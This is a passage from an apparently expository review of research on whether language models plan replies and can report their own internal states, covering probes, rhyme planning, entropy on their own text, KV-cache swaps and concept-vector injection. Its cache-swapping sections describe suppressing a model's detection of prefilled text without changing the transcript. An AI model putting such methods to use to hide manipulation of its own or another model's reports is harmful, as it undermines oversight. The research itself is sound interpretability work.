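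Some properties of a whole reply can also be predicted before the model writes it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations that eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters computed for a prompt. From those activations alone, the probes predicted better than chance which animal a model would put into a story, which option it would choose after explaining its reasoning, and how long its answer would be. The researchers also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and the chat versions' estimates correlated only slightly better, far less than the probes' predictions did. So the activations contained information about the reply that the models' own estimates didn't reflect.

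A probe can exploit anything that correlates with the outcome, though. For example, some questions call for long answers, and a person could often tell which ones by reading them. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the models use the information that the probes found.

Interventions give stronger evidence that a model uses a plan. The closest precedent that Asvin G. and Lindsey cite is a 2025 case study of Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features (internal components that stand for recognisable concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When they activated features for a different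 word at the line break in 25 random poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar case in code. A model was writing a function to form the largest number from a list of digits, and a feature promoted the word "sort" before the model reached the point where the word belonged. When that feature was suppressed, the model took a different approach and began by setting a running maximum to zero.

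Some models encode a plan without relying on it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied couplets in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with another rhyme. Gemma 3 27B followed the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, though this is a rough estimate from five pairs of prompts. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B almost never did. These two models changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the rhyme word in the first line, and this held at every layer. According to Ma and Rui, *What's the plan?* also found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters keep relying on that earlier word.

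Llama 3.1 70B therefore seems to write its second line by looking back at the cue, even though its activations at the line break contain information about the rhyme. Asvin G. and Lindsey used the same model to test whether a model compares its reply with an intention.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey note that during pretraining, a model learns to predict text by other writers, and its predictions don't affect what it reads next. A trained assistant, however, reads its own output all the time. It might benefit from registering whether its input is on-policy (text it generated itself in that context) or off-policy (text from elsewhere). Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that assistant training moves a model from simulating a character towards "enacting" one, and they looked for this change in the entropy of the model's predictions.

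When Llama 3.1 70B continued its own chat replies, the median entropy was 0.02 nats, compared with 1.74 nats on web pages. Those texts differ in subject, layout and author, so the researchers also ran a more controlled comparison. Llama and four other assistants (from the Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families) answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. Llama's entropy fell further when the answers were in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on the chat version's answers as on those of the other models.

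The abstract reports that entropy is three to four times lower on-policy across model families and sizes. But in the like-for-like comparison, the advantage was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

The effect also depends on training. OLMo 3 32B is available at several stages of training, so the researchers could follow one model through them. The base model did not distinguish its own text from that of other models. After supervised fine-tuning on example replies, its entropy was lower on its own text than on other models' text when the text was in the assistant's turn, but higher elsewhere. After the next stage, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, entropy was also lower on its own text in the user's turn and in text with no chat layout. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable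 answers then widened the gap somewhat.

It is surprising that the first two stages were enough, because neither trains the model on text it is generating at the time. The researchers suggest that training on assistant replies may make a model more confident during the assistant's turn, so its own replies contain few surprising tokens, and a run of unsurprising tokens may then make it more confident still.

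Giving the models a persona changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it. Each of the five models was still most certain when reading its own text, whether told to speak as a pirate or as a scientist. Llama's entropy was lower when its current persona matched the one the text was written under, and lowest when both were the default assistant.

None of this requires the model to remember having written anything. It could become more certain because the style is familiar, because the content suits its usual character, or because each word matches its predictions. Asvin G. and Lindsey suspect a mixture of these. They don't know how a model tells the two kinds of text apart, but they do identify one contributor, the model's record of how surprising each incoming token was.

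### How a surprising word changes the next prediction

If low surprise leads to confidence, text sampled at a low temperature should make a model increasingly certain, because low-temperature sampling picks likely tokens more often than the model's probabilities imply. Llama's base version behaved this way. As the text grew, its entropy fell at temperatures below one, stayed about level at one, and rose at a high temperature. Temperature therefore affected its uncertainty through the tokens alone. In the temperature tests by Song and colleagues, models showed no sign of using this kind of evidence when asked for a report.

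The researchers then measured the effect of one token at a time. They took a fixed context in which the model's next-token distribution had entropy $H$, appended a token from a chosen rank in that distribution, and measured the entropy $H'$ of the model's following prediction. They repeated this for 20 ranks per context, from the most likely token to much less likely ones. The change was roughly linear in the token's relative excess surprise:

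$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta, \qquad \Delta H = H' - H$$

The left side is the proportional change in the model's uncertainty from one position to the next. $S$ is the surprise of the appended token, so the fraction on the right measures how far that surprise was above or below its expected value under the model. The slope $a$ measures how sensitive later uncertainty is to an unexpected token. The intercept $\beta$ is the change after a token exactly as surprising as expected, since the fraction is then zero.

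The slope was similar for the chat model at the start of a reply, the chat model on web text, and the base model on web text. The intercept $\beta$ was near zero for both models on web text and strongly negative for chat. Because the average surprise of sampled text equals its entropy, $\beta$ is the average proportional change when a model reads tokens drawn from its own distribution. So in a chat, the model grows more certain even when the tokens are no more predictable than average.

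To illustrate the size of the difference with invented numbers, suppose that $H$ is 1 nat, $a$ is 0.2, and the intercept is either zero or −0.3.

| Surprise of the appended token | Next entropy if β = 0 | Next entropy if β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 0.9 nats | 0.6 nats |
| 1 nat (as expected) | 1.0 nats | 0.7 nats |
| 2.5 nats | 1.3 nats | 1.0 nats |
| 4 nats | 1.6 nats | 1.3 nats |

Setting the change to zero gives the surprise at which uncertainty stays the same, $S = H(1 - \beta/a)$. In the second case, the model's uncertainty falls unless a token's surprise reaches two and a half times the expected surprise.

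The chat figures come from only 20 prompts, all measured at the last position before the reply. Uncertainty may fall quickly there because the first word of a reply determines much of what follows. The negative $\beta$ could therefore apply only to the start of the assistant's turn.

To find out whether Llama uses a representation of surprise, the researchers grouped its activations by how surprising the incoming token had been and averaged each group. The averages formed a curve ordered from low to high surprise. The researchers then pushed the activations in layers 0 to 39 towards different points on that curve. The model's output entropy rose when they pushed towards high surprise and fell when they pushed towards low surprise.

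The activations also represented the model's own entropy along a curve, which a probe could read just as easily. But pushing activations along that curve, over a range of 0.93 nats, changed the output entropy in chat by only 0.04 nats. The model encodes its uncertainty there but doesn't rely on that representation to set its output entropy, much as Llama encodes a rhyme at the line break without using it.

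Surprise is the more useful of the two for a self-report because it links a token to an earlier prediction. In principle, a model could use its record of surprise to answer "Did you mean to say that?"

Llama's activations also differ depending on who wrote the text. The researchers replaced Llama's replies with replies from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, in the same chat format. The directions that encoded surprise and entropy when Llama read these replies were nearly unrelated to the ones that encoded them when it read its own. This suggests that Llama processes its own text differently, but the much smaller model's replies also differ in style and quality, so authorship may not be the cause.

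### Committing to a topic

The next experiments concerned what a model was about to discuss. Asvin G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of questions on subjects such as food, sport and philosophers. One question in each pair left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." The other named a specific topic, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting." Both questions in a pair had the same number of tokens, which later let the researchers replace the cached entries of one with those of the other.

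The researchers sampled 50 replies to each open question, at temperature 1, from the chat and base versions of Llama. The chat model repeated its most common topic more often than the base model in every domain, and it named fewer different topics. The researchers describe this as a fall in "semantic entropy", or uncertainty about the topic rather than the next token, and conclude that the model commits to a topic before its first word.

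The samples show that Llama usually ends up with the same food, but not that it commits to that food before the first word. It could work out its favourite when it reaches the place in the sentence where the food has to appear. The guessing games had the same ambiguity. Evidence of an earlier commitment has to come from the activations.

The team next tested whether contradicting the supposed plan affects the model. They took the opening of the chat model's answer to each specific question, such as "Haggis is", and placed it at the start of a reply to either the specific question or the open one. After the open question, the opening usually clashed with the food the model would have chosen. They then measured the average entropy from the sixth token to the 300th. In the chat model, entropy was higher after the open question in all eight domains. In the base model it was lower, perhaps because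 naming a topic narrowed down a continuation that could otherwise have gone anywhere. (One sentence in the paper states the chat result the other way round, but the chart, the heading and the abstract agree on the direction given here.)

This fits the idea that a broken plan makes a model less certain, but the two conditions also differ in the question. A reply to "Describe haggis" might be more predictable for 300 tokens because the user asked for a description. A better control would keep the open question and compare "Haggis is" with the same opening about Llama's favourite food. If the clash with a plan causes the uncertainty, only the haggis opening should raise the entropy.

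### Replacing the question in the cache

Raised entropy is a side effect that the model doesn't report. To study the model's reports, the researchers gave Llama a system prompt saying that there was a 50% chance they had written the beginning of its reply. Llama had to answer the question, analyse its answer for signs of this, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". Before Llama gave its verdict, the researchers changed the stored states it could read from the conversation, without changing the text.

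The researchers ran the model on "Describe haggis" and saved the keys and values it computed for the user's tokens. In a separate conversation, they replaced the keys and values of "Think of a food" with the saved ones from a chosen moment onward. In the strictest version, they made the swap after the model had finished its answer, just before it began its analysis with words such as "Now let me". They left the cached keys and values for the answer unchanged.

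The experiment ran in two directions, shown here with haggis as the example.

| | Question as written | Reply | Verdict without the swap | Entries swapped in | Verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inducing a false alarm | Think of a food | Llama's own free choice | Not prefilled | Describe haggis | Prefilled |
| Suppressing a detection | Think of a food | Opens with the researchers' text about haggis | Prefilled | Describe haggis | Not prefilled |

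The researchers induced false alarms in all eight domains. They counted a domain as a success if the swap worked at any of the starting moments they tried, so each domain had several chances to succeed, and eight out of eight looks more impressive than the count at any one moment would. A swap at the first token worked in five of the eight. In a caption, the researchers make the stronger claim that any starting moment produces the same result.

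For the opposite direction, they used the five domains in which openings of 4 to 15 tokens reliably led Llama to report a prefill: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. Before the swap, Llama's probability of answering "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards it was 0.16 for elements and below 0.01 for the other four. The team chose these domains because detection worked there, so the starting figures don't measure how well Llama detects prefills in general.

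The late swap is the most informative version because the reply was already complete, so the swap could not have changed its wording. An earlier swap might also change what the model goes on to write. The question and answer in the transcript were the same with or without the late swap, so the change in the verdict came from the stored activations and not through the visible text.

General damage to the cache is an unlikely explanation, because the same operation made the model suspicious in one case and trusting in the other. Swapping caches also doesn't necessarily make a model incoherent. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), which moved cached entries between base models and their fine-tuned versions, found that judges rated the resulting answers about as fluent as ordinary ones. The one major exception was a task in which models convert sentences into nested labels. With the most extensive swap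 in one direction, 17% to 41% of answers fell into repetitive loops, depending on the model.

It is unclear how much the verdict depends on the model's written analysis. The researchers measured the verdict's probability after the model had written several sentences about its reply. It wrote them after the swap, so they may already have reflected the altered question, and the verdict may have followed from them. In that case, the swapped entries would still have influenced the analysis internally, but the model could have reached its verdict by reading what it had just written.

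### Two kinds of recognition

The late swap suggests that Llama doesn't reach a verdict while it processes the reply. If it had recorded "this opening is not mine" at the word "Haggis", that record would have stayed in the cache, because the researchers didn't change the entries for the reply. Yet the model's probability of answering "prefilled" fell to almost zero. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model makes the comparison when it has to give the verdict, by looking back at the user's turn and the content of the reply.

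This separates the verdict from the automatic response to surprise. How surprising "Haggis" was as the start of a reply to "Think of a food" was fixed when the word arrived, and the later swap didn't change it. The researchers also tested this separation directly. For each layer, they calculated how the attention heads' output would differ between the original and swapped user entries. They then split that difference into a part along the directions that represent surprise and entropy, and a part containing everything else.

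Adding only the surprise and entropy part did not change the verdict, while adding only the rest reproduced the full effect. So the information that changed the verdict was not in the surprise and entropy directions that the researchers had identified. The test can't rule out that surprise is represented in directions their averaging missed, or that it affects verdicts made without intervention.

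The split may also explain why predictability seemed to drive models' preference for their own text but barely affected their claims of authorship. A model's confidence may depend on how surprising the text is, while its explicit answers may depend on something else. However, the evidence for the split comes from a single model, and the studies of preference and authorship used complete texts in new contexts.

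A model may therefore react to inserted text without being able to report it, or report it without any unusual rise in uncertainty. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that text placed in a model's reply changes its later behaviour, so a model prefilled with a good line of reasoning is "in an unfamiliar state". This complicates the use of prefills in training and testing, even when the model never mentions them.

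### A changed intention or a changed question

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the swap as replacing Llama's stored intention, but the replaced entries also encode the user's request. The words "Think of a food" remained in the transcript, while their cached entries now came from "Describe haggis", so Llama retrieved a request to describe haggis when it attended to them.

A model with no stored intention would then behave the same way. If the user seems to have asked for haggis and the reply is about pizza, the reply doesn't fit the request, and "prefilled" is a reasonable explanation when the prompt puts the chance of a prefill at one half. A reply that begins "Haggis is" does fit, so there is no mismatch to explain. The table compares a model that checks its reply against the topic it had planned with a model that only checks whether the reply suits the request.

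| Question in the cache | Reply | Verdict from checking the plan | Verdict from checking the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a food | Llama's own choice | Not prefilled | Not prefilled |
| Think of a food | Haggis, prefilled | Prefilled | Not prefilled |
| Describe haggis (swapped in) | Llama's own choice | Prefilled | Prefilled |
| Describe haggis (swapped in) | Haggis, prefilled | Not prefilled | Not prefilled |

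Llama may have misremembered the question rather than its own intention. Both accounts predict the same verdicts in the last two rows, which are the swaps. They differ only in the second row, which involves no swap. Haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", so a model that checked only the request should have accepted it. Llama rejected such answers with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 across the five domains.

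That result supports the idea that Llama compared the reply with its own preference, but the wording of the openings could also explain it. "Haggis is" came from an answer to "Describe haggis", and it doesn't suit a question that asks the model to choose a food first. In one reply without a prefill, shown in the paper, Llama begins "The concept I've chosen to explain is" and later calls this a natural starting point. The system prompt also told the model to consider whether its first sentence used phrasing it would naturally choose. A careful reader with the same instructions might well flag "Haggis is" without knowing Llama's favourite food. The opening does fit once the question in the cache is changed to "Describe haggis".

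A small change to the experiment would rule out this explanation. The researchers could begin Llama's reply to "Think of a food" with "The food I've chosen is haggis" in some trials and name Llama's usual choice instead in others. A reader who doesn't know the model would find both replies equally suitable, so if Llama flags only haggis, it is using its own preference. Giving the transcripts to other models would also help, since the paper doesn't test whether outside readers would reach the same verdicts.

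Even if Llama clearly preferred its own choice, it could have stored that choice before replying or worked it out again when asked for the verdict. The swap offers evidence on which happened. The last position before the reply holds the finished forecast and comes after the user's words. The verdict changed after the swap, even though the entries at that position would still have come from the original run if the researchers replaced only the entries for the user's tokens, as they describe.

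This is one of the mixed caches that would separate the two accounts in Lindsey's experiment on prefilled words, because it alters the earlier text but leaves the positions just before the reply unchanged. A model that retrieved its finished forecast from those positions should have kept its original verdict. Llama's behaviour therefore fits better with a model that goes back to the user's turn, either to read the request or to recompute its answer. The rhyme results for Llama 3.1 70B also fit this explanation, since that model kept returning to the cue word and did not use the information at the line break.

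The intention could still be stored at the user's tokens, as Asvin G. and Lindsey propose. By the end of "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the activations could already favour a particular food. The researchers swapped the whole question, so they can't tell whether the relevant information was at the word that named the topic or at the words after it. Both questions in the food pair end with "and explain why you find it interesting", so a narrower swap could replace only the entries for those shared words. If this changed the verdict, the change would not come from Llama rereading the word "haggis", although the entries might still contain a summary of the request.

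A still better test would keep the request the same and change only the plan. Researchers could steer Llama towards haggis at the position just before its reply to the open question, then prefill the haggis sentence and remove the steering before asking for a verdict. If Llama accepted the sentence after steering but rejected it without steering, that would be evidence of a stored intention that differs from anything the user said. The steering would have to leave the entries for the question unchanged, and a vector for another food should not have the same effect.

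The evidence is also narrow. It comes from eight pairs of simple questions, only five of which were used for the direction with the largest changes in probability, and from one model that the researchers describe as well behind the leading ones. They haven't tested longer records in which a model's own words alternate with documents and program output, and the model would have to keep track of many intentions.

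The prompt also makes the setting more artificial, because it would lead even an indifferent reader to compare the reply with the question. If the model makes this comparison only on demand, as Asvin G. and Lindsey propose, nothing would trigger it when a user simply continues the conversation.

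## Reporting internal states that never appeared in the text

In the prefill and cache-swapping experiments, the model judged a reply that was in the conversation. A stricter test is to ask the model about an internal state that never appeared in the text. The guessing games tried to do this, but nobody could tell whether the model had chosen anything. When researchers add a concept vector to a model's activations, they know which concept they added, and a reader can't detect it from the transcript.

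### A word in mind and a sentence on the page

In Lindsey's naming experiment, models named a concept injected over a sentence much more often than the 10% expected from guessing, and could still copy the sentence exactly. To compare models, he counted a success only if a model did both for the same sentence and concept. At their best settings, all the models scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 scored highest.

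Lindsey didn't find this very surprising, because earlier research had shown that the middle layers hold representations more abstract than the words. He found it more interesting that the question determined which of the two the model reported.

In this experiment, an earlier activation affected a later answer by an internal route. But the model only has to output whatever the altered sentence makes likely, without representing that it had a thought, so the experiment doesn't test Lindsey's fourth condition, metacognitive representation.

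### Noticing a thought before mentioning it

In Lindsey's other, more demanding test, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. Lindsey injected a concept starting just before this question and continuing until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success if the model said yes, named the right concept, claimed to detect it before writing the word, and stayed coherent.

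Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. With no injection, none of the production models claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials, which is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

The order matters because a model that writes the injected word before reporting the injection can notice the word by reading it. In one trial with a vector for "amphitheaters", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. It had probably learned of the injection from its own output. In another trial, with a vector for "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm, so the injected concept shaped its words without producing a correct report.

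Lindsey tested whether models claim to detect a concept just so they can talk about it. He changed the question so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept it liked. The success rate was 18% over 50 trials, about the same as before, so the models weren't claiming detections just to talk about the concept.

Other results suggest that detecting an injection doesn't require knowing its content. The model noticed no random vectors until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it noticed 9 in 100. It detected subtracted concept vectors about as well as added ones, at a suitable strength. With both random and subtracted vectors, the words the model claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern.

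The test also provides little evidence about access to earlier states, because the injection was still running while the model answered. The model was reporting something about its current activations. To test memory of an earlier state, researchers have to stop the injection before they ask.

### Injecting a concept into a cached turn

*Latent Introspection* (ICML 2026) does this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model with 64 layers. The first user message describes the experiment, and the researchers supply the model's reply, an empty pair of brackets. They inject a concept vector into layers 21 to 42 while the model processes and caches these two messages. They then remove the vector, ask whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message, and begin its answer with "The answer is".

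The model has produced no strange output from which it could infer the concept, so any difference in its answer must come from the cached keys and values.

The researchers read the probability of "yes" as the next token directly from the network, without sampling answers. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, 2025), an earlier write-up by one of them, reports that the model denied any injection after Vogel had injected "cat", even though the probability of "yes" had risen from 0.150% to 0.522%. Establishing a difference that small by sampling would take thousands of replies.

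*Latent Introspection* found that, averaged over nine concepts, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% when the prompt described the experiment accurately and gave no background. When the researchers added a document that explained how the cache carries information between positions and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

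The rate at which the model reported an injection when there was none rose by only 0.6 points, but it should have risen sharply if the document had simply made the model agree more. The document also lengthened the text over which the researchers injected the concept, so they tested Latin filler of the same length as a substitute. With the accurate description of the experiment, filler and other unrelated documents gave a balanced accuracy of at most 57%, compared with about 70% for the document on introspection.

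Results from other prompts are harder to interpret. When the researchers said only that they could make a concept more "salient" and asked whether one seemed so, accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%, and was highest with the Latin filler. When they falsely said they had fine-tuned the model's weights, the introspection document raised accuracy to 84%, higher than with the true description. So the model doesn't seem able to identify how it was altered. As the researchers acknowledge, the model may also answer "yes" to a question about salience simply because the injected concept is still active in the cache.

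Two larger models reacted differently to the same document. The table gives balanced accuracy with the accurate description of the experiment.

| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama fell below chance because, with the document, it said "yes" in 97% of the trials without an injection. A negative result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence, as is a positive result from the best of 24 prompts. The stronger evidence is that injection changed the answers at all after the vector was removed.

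The model had this state while reading a message and a reply that someone else had written. The experiment shows that later answers can depend on such a state, but it doesn't test whether a model can recover what it intended to say or why it said it.

### Signals that fade before the answer

To find out where the "yes" signal arises, the researchers used the logit lens. A transformer normally converts only its last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer $\ell$:

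$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at that layer, LayerNorm rescales it, and the matrix $W_U$ converts the result into a score for each vocabulary item. These scores roughly indicate which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

In Qwen, the injection ended at layer 42, but the signal appeared only around layer 48. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% between layers 58 and 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Someone who looked only at the sampled answer would therefore miss most of the signal.

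Vogel found a smaller rise in "yes" even without an injection, so the high value in those layers doesn't by itself show a hidden correct answer. The relevant evidence is the gap between the two conditions. Vogel also warned that the logit lens can mislead.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald report a similar pattern in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the model denied an injection that had taken place, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and then the late layers suppressed it. On factual questions whose answer was "no", injection mostly left the ratio at or below its usual level.

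*Latent Introspection* suggests three possible causes for the suppression but doesn't test them. Assistant training may discourage claims about unusual abilities, ordinary text may make such claims unlikely, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to "no".

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) traces Gemma 3 27B's detection of injected concepts to a circuit in which early "evidence carrier" features suppress later "gate" features that produce a default "no". Removing the directions associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The ability was absent in base models. Lindsey likewise found that none of the base models he tested detected injections more often than they raised false alarms. Assistant training may therefore help create the ability as well as hide it.

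### Which concept it was

A "yes" could be a reaction to any disturbance. The *Latent Introspection* team therefore also asked which concept they had injected, giving the model a numbered list of nine concepts and "no injection" in shuffled order. They read the probabilities of the digits, dropped "no injection", and measured how much the model's choice revealed about the concept:

$$I = H(\text{predicted}) - H(\text{predicted} \mid \text{injected})$$

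$H$ is entropy in bits. This quantity, called mutual information, is zero if the predictions don't depend on what the researchers inject. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would give $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits.

With the accurate description of the experiment, the document on introspection raised mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. A value of 1.05 bits is roughly like narrowing nine equally likely options to between four and five. The highest value over all 24 prompts was 1.66 bits, or about three options. That prompt combined poetic language about "echoing" concepts with a text on the history of introspection in human psychology.

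Accuracy varied widely between concepts. With the accurate description and the introspection document, the model gave "programming" 99.7% probability when that concept was injected. But it also gave "programming" an average of 43% across all injected concepts, so a general bias toward that answer explains much of this success. The result for "love" is better evidence, because the model gave it 38.9% when it was injected and an average of 4.8% across all injected concepts. The model almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

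These figures come from the logit lens at layer 62. The information drops in the final layers, so the model's actual answers would reveal less. Still, the digit for each concept changed from trial to trial, so a general tendency to write "love" couldn't produce the right number. Some information about the concept had to remain in the cache and help the model choose from the list.

### Detecting something without knowing what

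Lederman and Mahowald doubt that detecting a thought depends much on its content. They repeated Lindsey's detection test with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 1.3% to 13.9%. For Llama, the ranges were 4.3% to 31.7% and 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without an injection.

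When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if detection depended on content, wrong guesses should at least be related to the injected concept.

Three further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming its concept. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the name of the concept. Naming improved more than detection, by up to 17.7 percentage points compared with 11.4 in Qwen. Without an injection, neither model falsely reported one because of the odd word. In the second, they stopped the injection at the end of the user's message. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in the later half of the layers, the model mentioned the concept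 much less often. In the third, they measured how far into the reply the guesses appeared. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and right ones after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

In the second experiment, the model still detected the injection when it covered only the user's message, so it must have relied on activations from before its reply. When the injection was at an earlier layer, it also mentioned the concept. Some information about the concept therefore carried over, although it may have made the word more likely without the model recognising it as an injected thought.

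Lederman and Mahowald make the same objection to the identification results in *Latent Introspection*, which show that the effects of an injection persist but not that the model recognises them. *Latent Introspection* accepts this. It claims only that the model's responses carry information about whether a concept was injected and which one, and it leaves open whether the model monitors its own states. The smaller claim is enough for the question of access to earlier activations.

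The two studies also use different tasks. Naming one of 821 concepts without a list resembles recall, while choosing one of nine from a list resembles recognition. Seeing the word "truth" in the list gives the model something to match against the cache. Without the list, a model with a faint trace might well default to "apple".

The controls in Lederman and Mahowald's study weaken the detection result. At many layers, a model under injection was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself, though it had no evidence about the other model. At a layer where this bias was smaller, Qwen still claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so its answers still depended somewhat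 on the question.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap between reports about the model itself and reports about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this interpretation when they found that the prompt about the other model was much longer. Equally long prompts about the model itself also produced few reports.

### Injections that weaken every answer

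*Introspection or entropy?*, an online post about 14 open models, attributes the "yes" answers to a loss of confidence. The author measured the gap between the scores of "YES" and "NO", called logits, before the model converts them into probabilities. For each model, the post compares how far injection moves this gap on the detection question and on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?":

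$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{detection}} - \Delta_{\text{factual}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change the injection causes in the gap. Probabilities can hide such changes. If the gap moves from −10 to −6, the chance of "yes" rises from about 0.005% to 0.25%, which looks like no effect. The same shift from −4 to 0 raises it from 1.8% to 50%. Asking whether a model says "yes" to obviously false statements is therefore a weak control, because the gap starts so far below zero that even a large shift can't change the answer.

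Across the 14 models, the average score was 0.013, with a confidence interval that included zero. Individual models had large effects in opposite directions, such as +3.27 for Llama-3B and −2.83 for Qwen-32B. Some models could still have the ability, but the near-zero average shows that a typical "yes" isn't good evidence of it.

The author found that a question's usual answer predicted how injection would shift the response. Strong "no" answers moved towards "yes" and vice versa, as if injection were pulling all answers towards even odds. When the questions were reversed ("Was this a control trial?"), individual models' results were erratic, but the overall pattern was similar.

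In another test, the author asked models about one concept while injecting a very different one. A model that can identify the injected concept should say "yes" to a question about oceans more readily when the injected concept is oceans than when it is masquerades. No model showed a significant difference. This supports the view that models detect an injection without identifying its content, at least with these prompts.

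One of the *Latent Introspection* researchers commented on the post that its author had left the injection running while the models answered. This adds noise to the output and makes the concept word more likely, so the experiment can't distinguish introspection from steering. In the *Latent Introspection* experiment, the vector was removed before the model read the question.

That reply answers the objection about naming better than the one about "yes". In *Detecting the Disturbance* (first circulated as *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) confined the injection to one sentence in Llama 3.1 8B and asked whether the model had detected a thought there. At the first layer and the highest strength, its adjusted accuracy was 97.3%. But the same injection shifted the answers to unrelated factual questions about as much, by 3.22 logits compared with 3.19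 for the detection question. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. An injection can therefore bias answers towards "yes" after it has stopped.

Vogel's figures allow a rough check of whether this also explains the Qwen result. With the informative document, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" on the detection question from 0.757% to 53.125%, a shift of about 5.0 in log-odds (equivalent to the logit gap when only two answers are possible). On factual questions with the same long prompt, the probability rose from 0.001% to 0.005%, a shift of about 1.6, though this is approximate because the published control figures have only one significant digit. A pull towards even odds should have moved the factual answers further, because they were firmer to begin with, but the detection answer moved about three times as far. Without the document,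 the shift on the detection question was only about 1.3, which a general bias could easily explain.

The newer controls in *Latent Introspection* mostly support the same conclusion. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. But injection also shifted the answers to some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. With several prompts, it shifted the answers to these questions more than the answers about injection.

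### Questions that a bias towards "yes" can't answer

Hahami and colleagues also devised tasks in which a bias toward answering "yes" wouldn't help. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked for the number of that sentence. Each sentence was the target in turn, so a preference for one position or an odd sentence couldn't raise the score. With an injection at layer 2, accuracy reached 88%, compared with 10% for guessing. In another task, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, and the model picked the sentence with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time.

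Both abilities disappeared when the vector was injected after about the tenth layer. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model needs many layers to process the disturbance before its effect fades. A vector added at layer 2 also acts on something close to the raw words, so the model may just find one sentence harder to make sense of. The model would still be using information that isn't in the transcript, but that information would be about a sentence seeming strange rather than about what the model had been thinking.

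Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish an unusual internal state from an unusual prompt. In their "gaslight" condition, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had to choose between reporting an injected thought and reporting nothing, they often reported an injected thought in the gaslight trials too. When they could also report a manipulated prompt, they still failed to distinguish manipulated prompts from injected thoughts. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in Lindsey's test may reflect sensitivity to anything unusual.

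*Latent Introspection* answers that a manipulated prompt also changes a model's activations, so a model may have access to the change and be confused about its source. Moreover, the gaslight instruction is in the text, and an outside reader given the three options could easily spot it. A model that misses it is failing at a task it could solve by reading, so its failure is weak evidence about its access to activations. The failure does mean that a report of an "injected thought" shouldn't count as evidence that somebody altered the model.

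### States that a model produces itself

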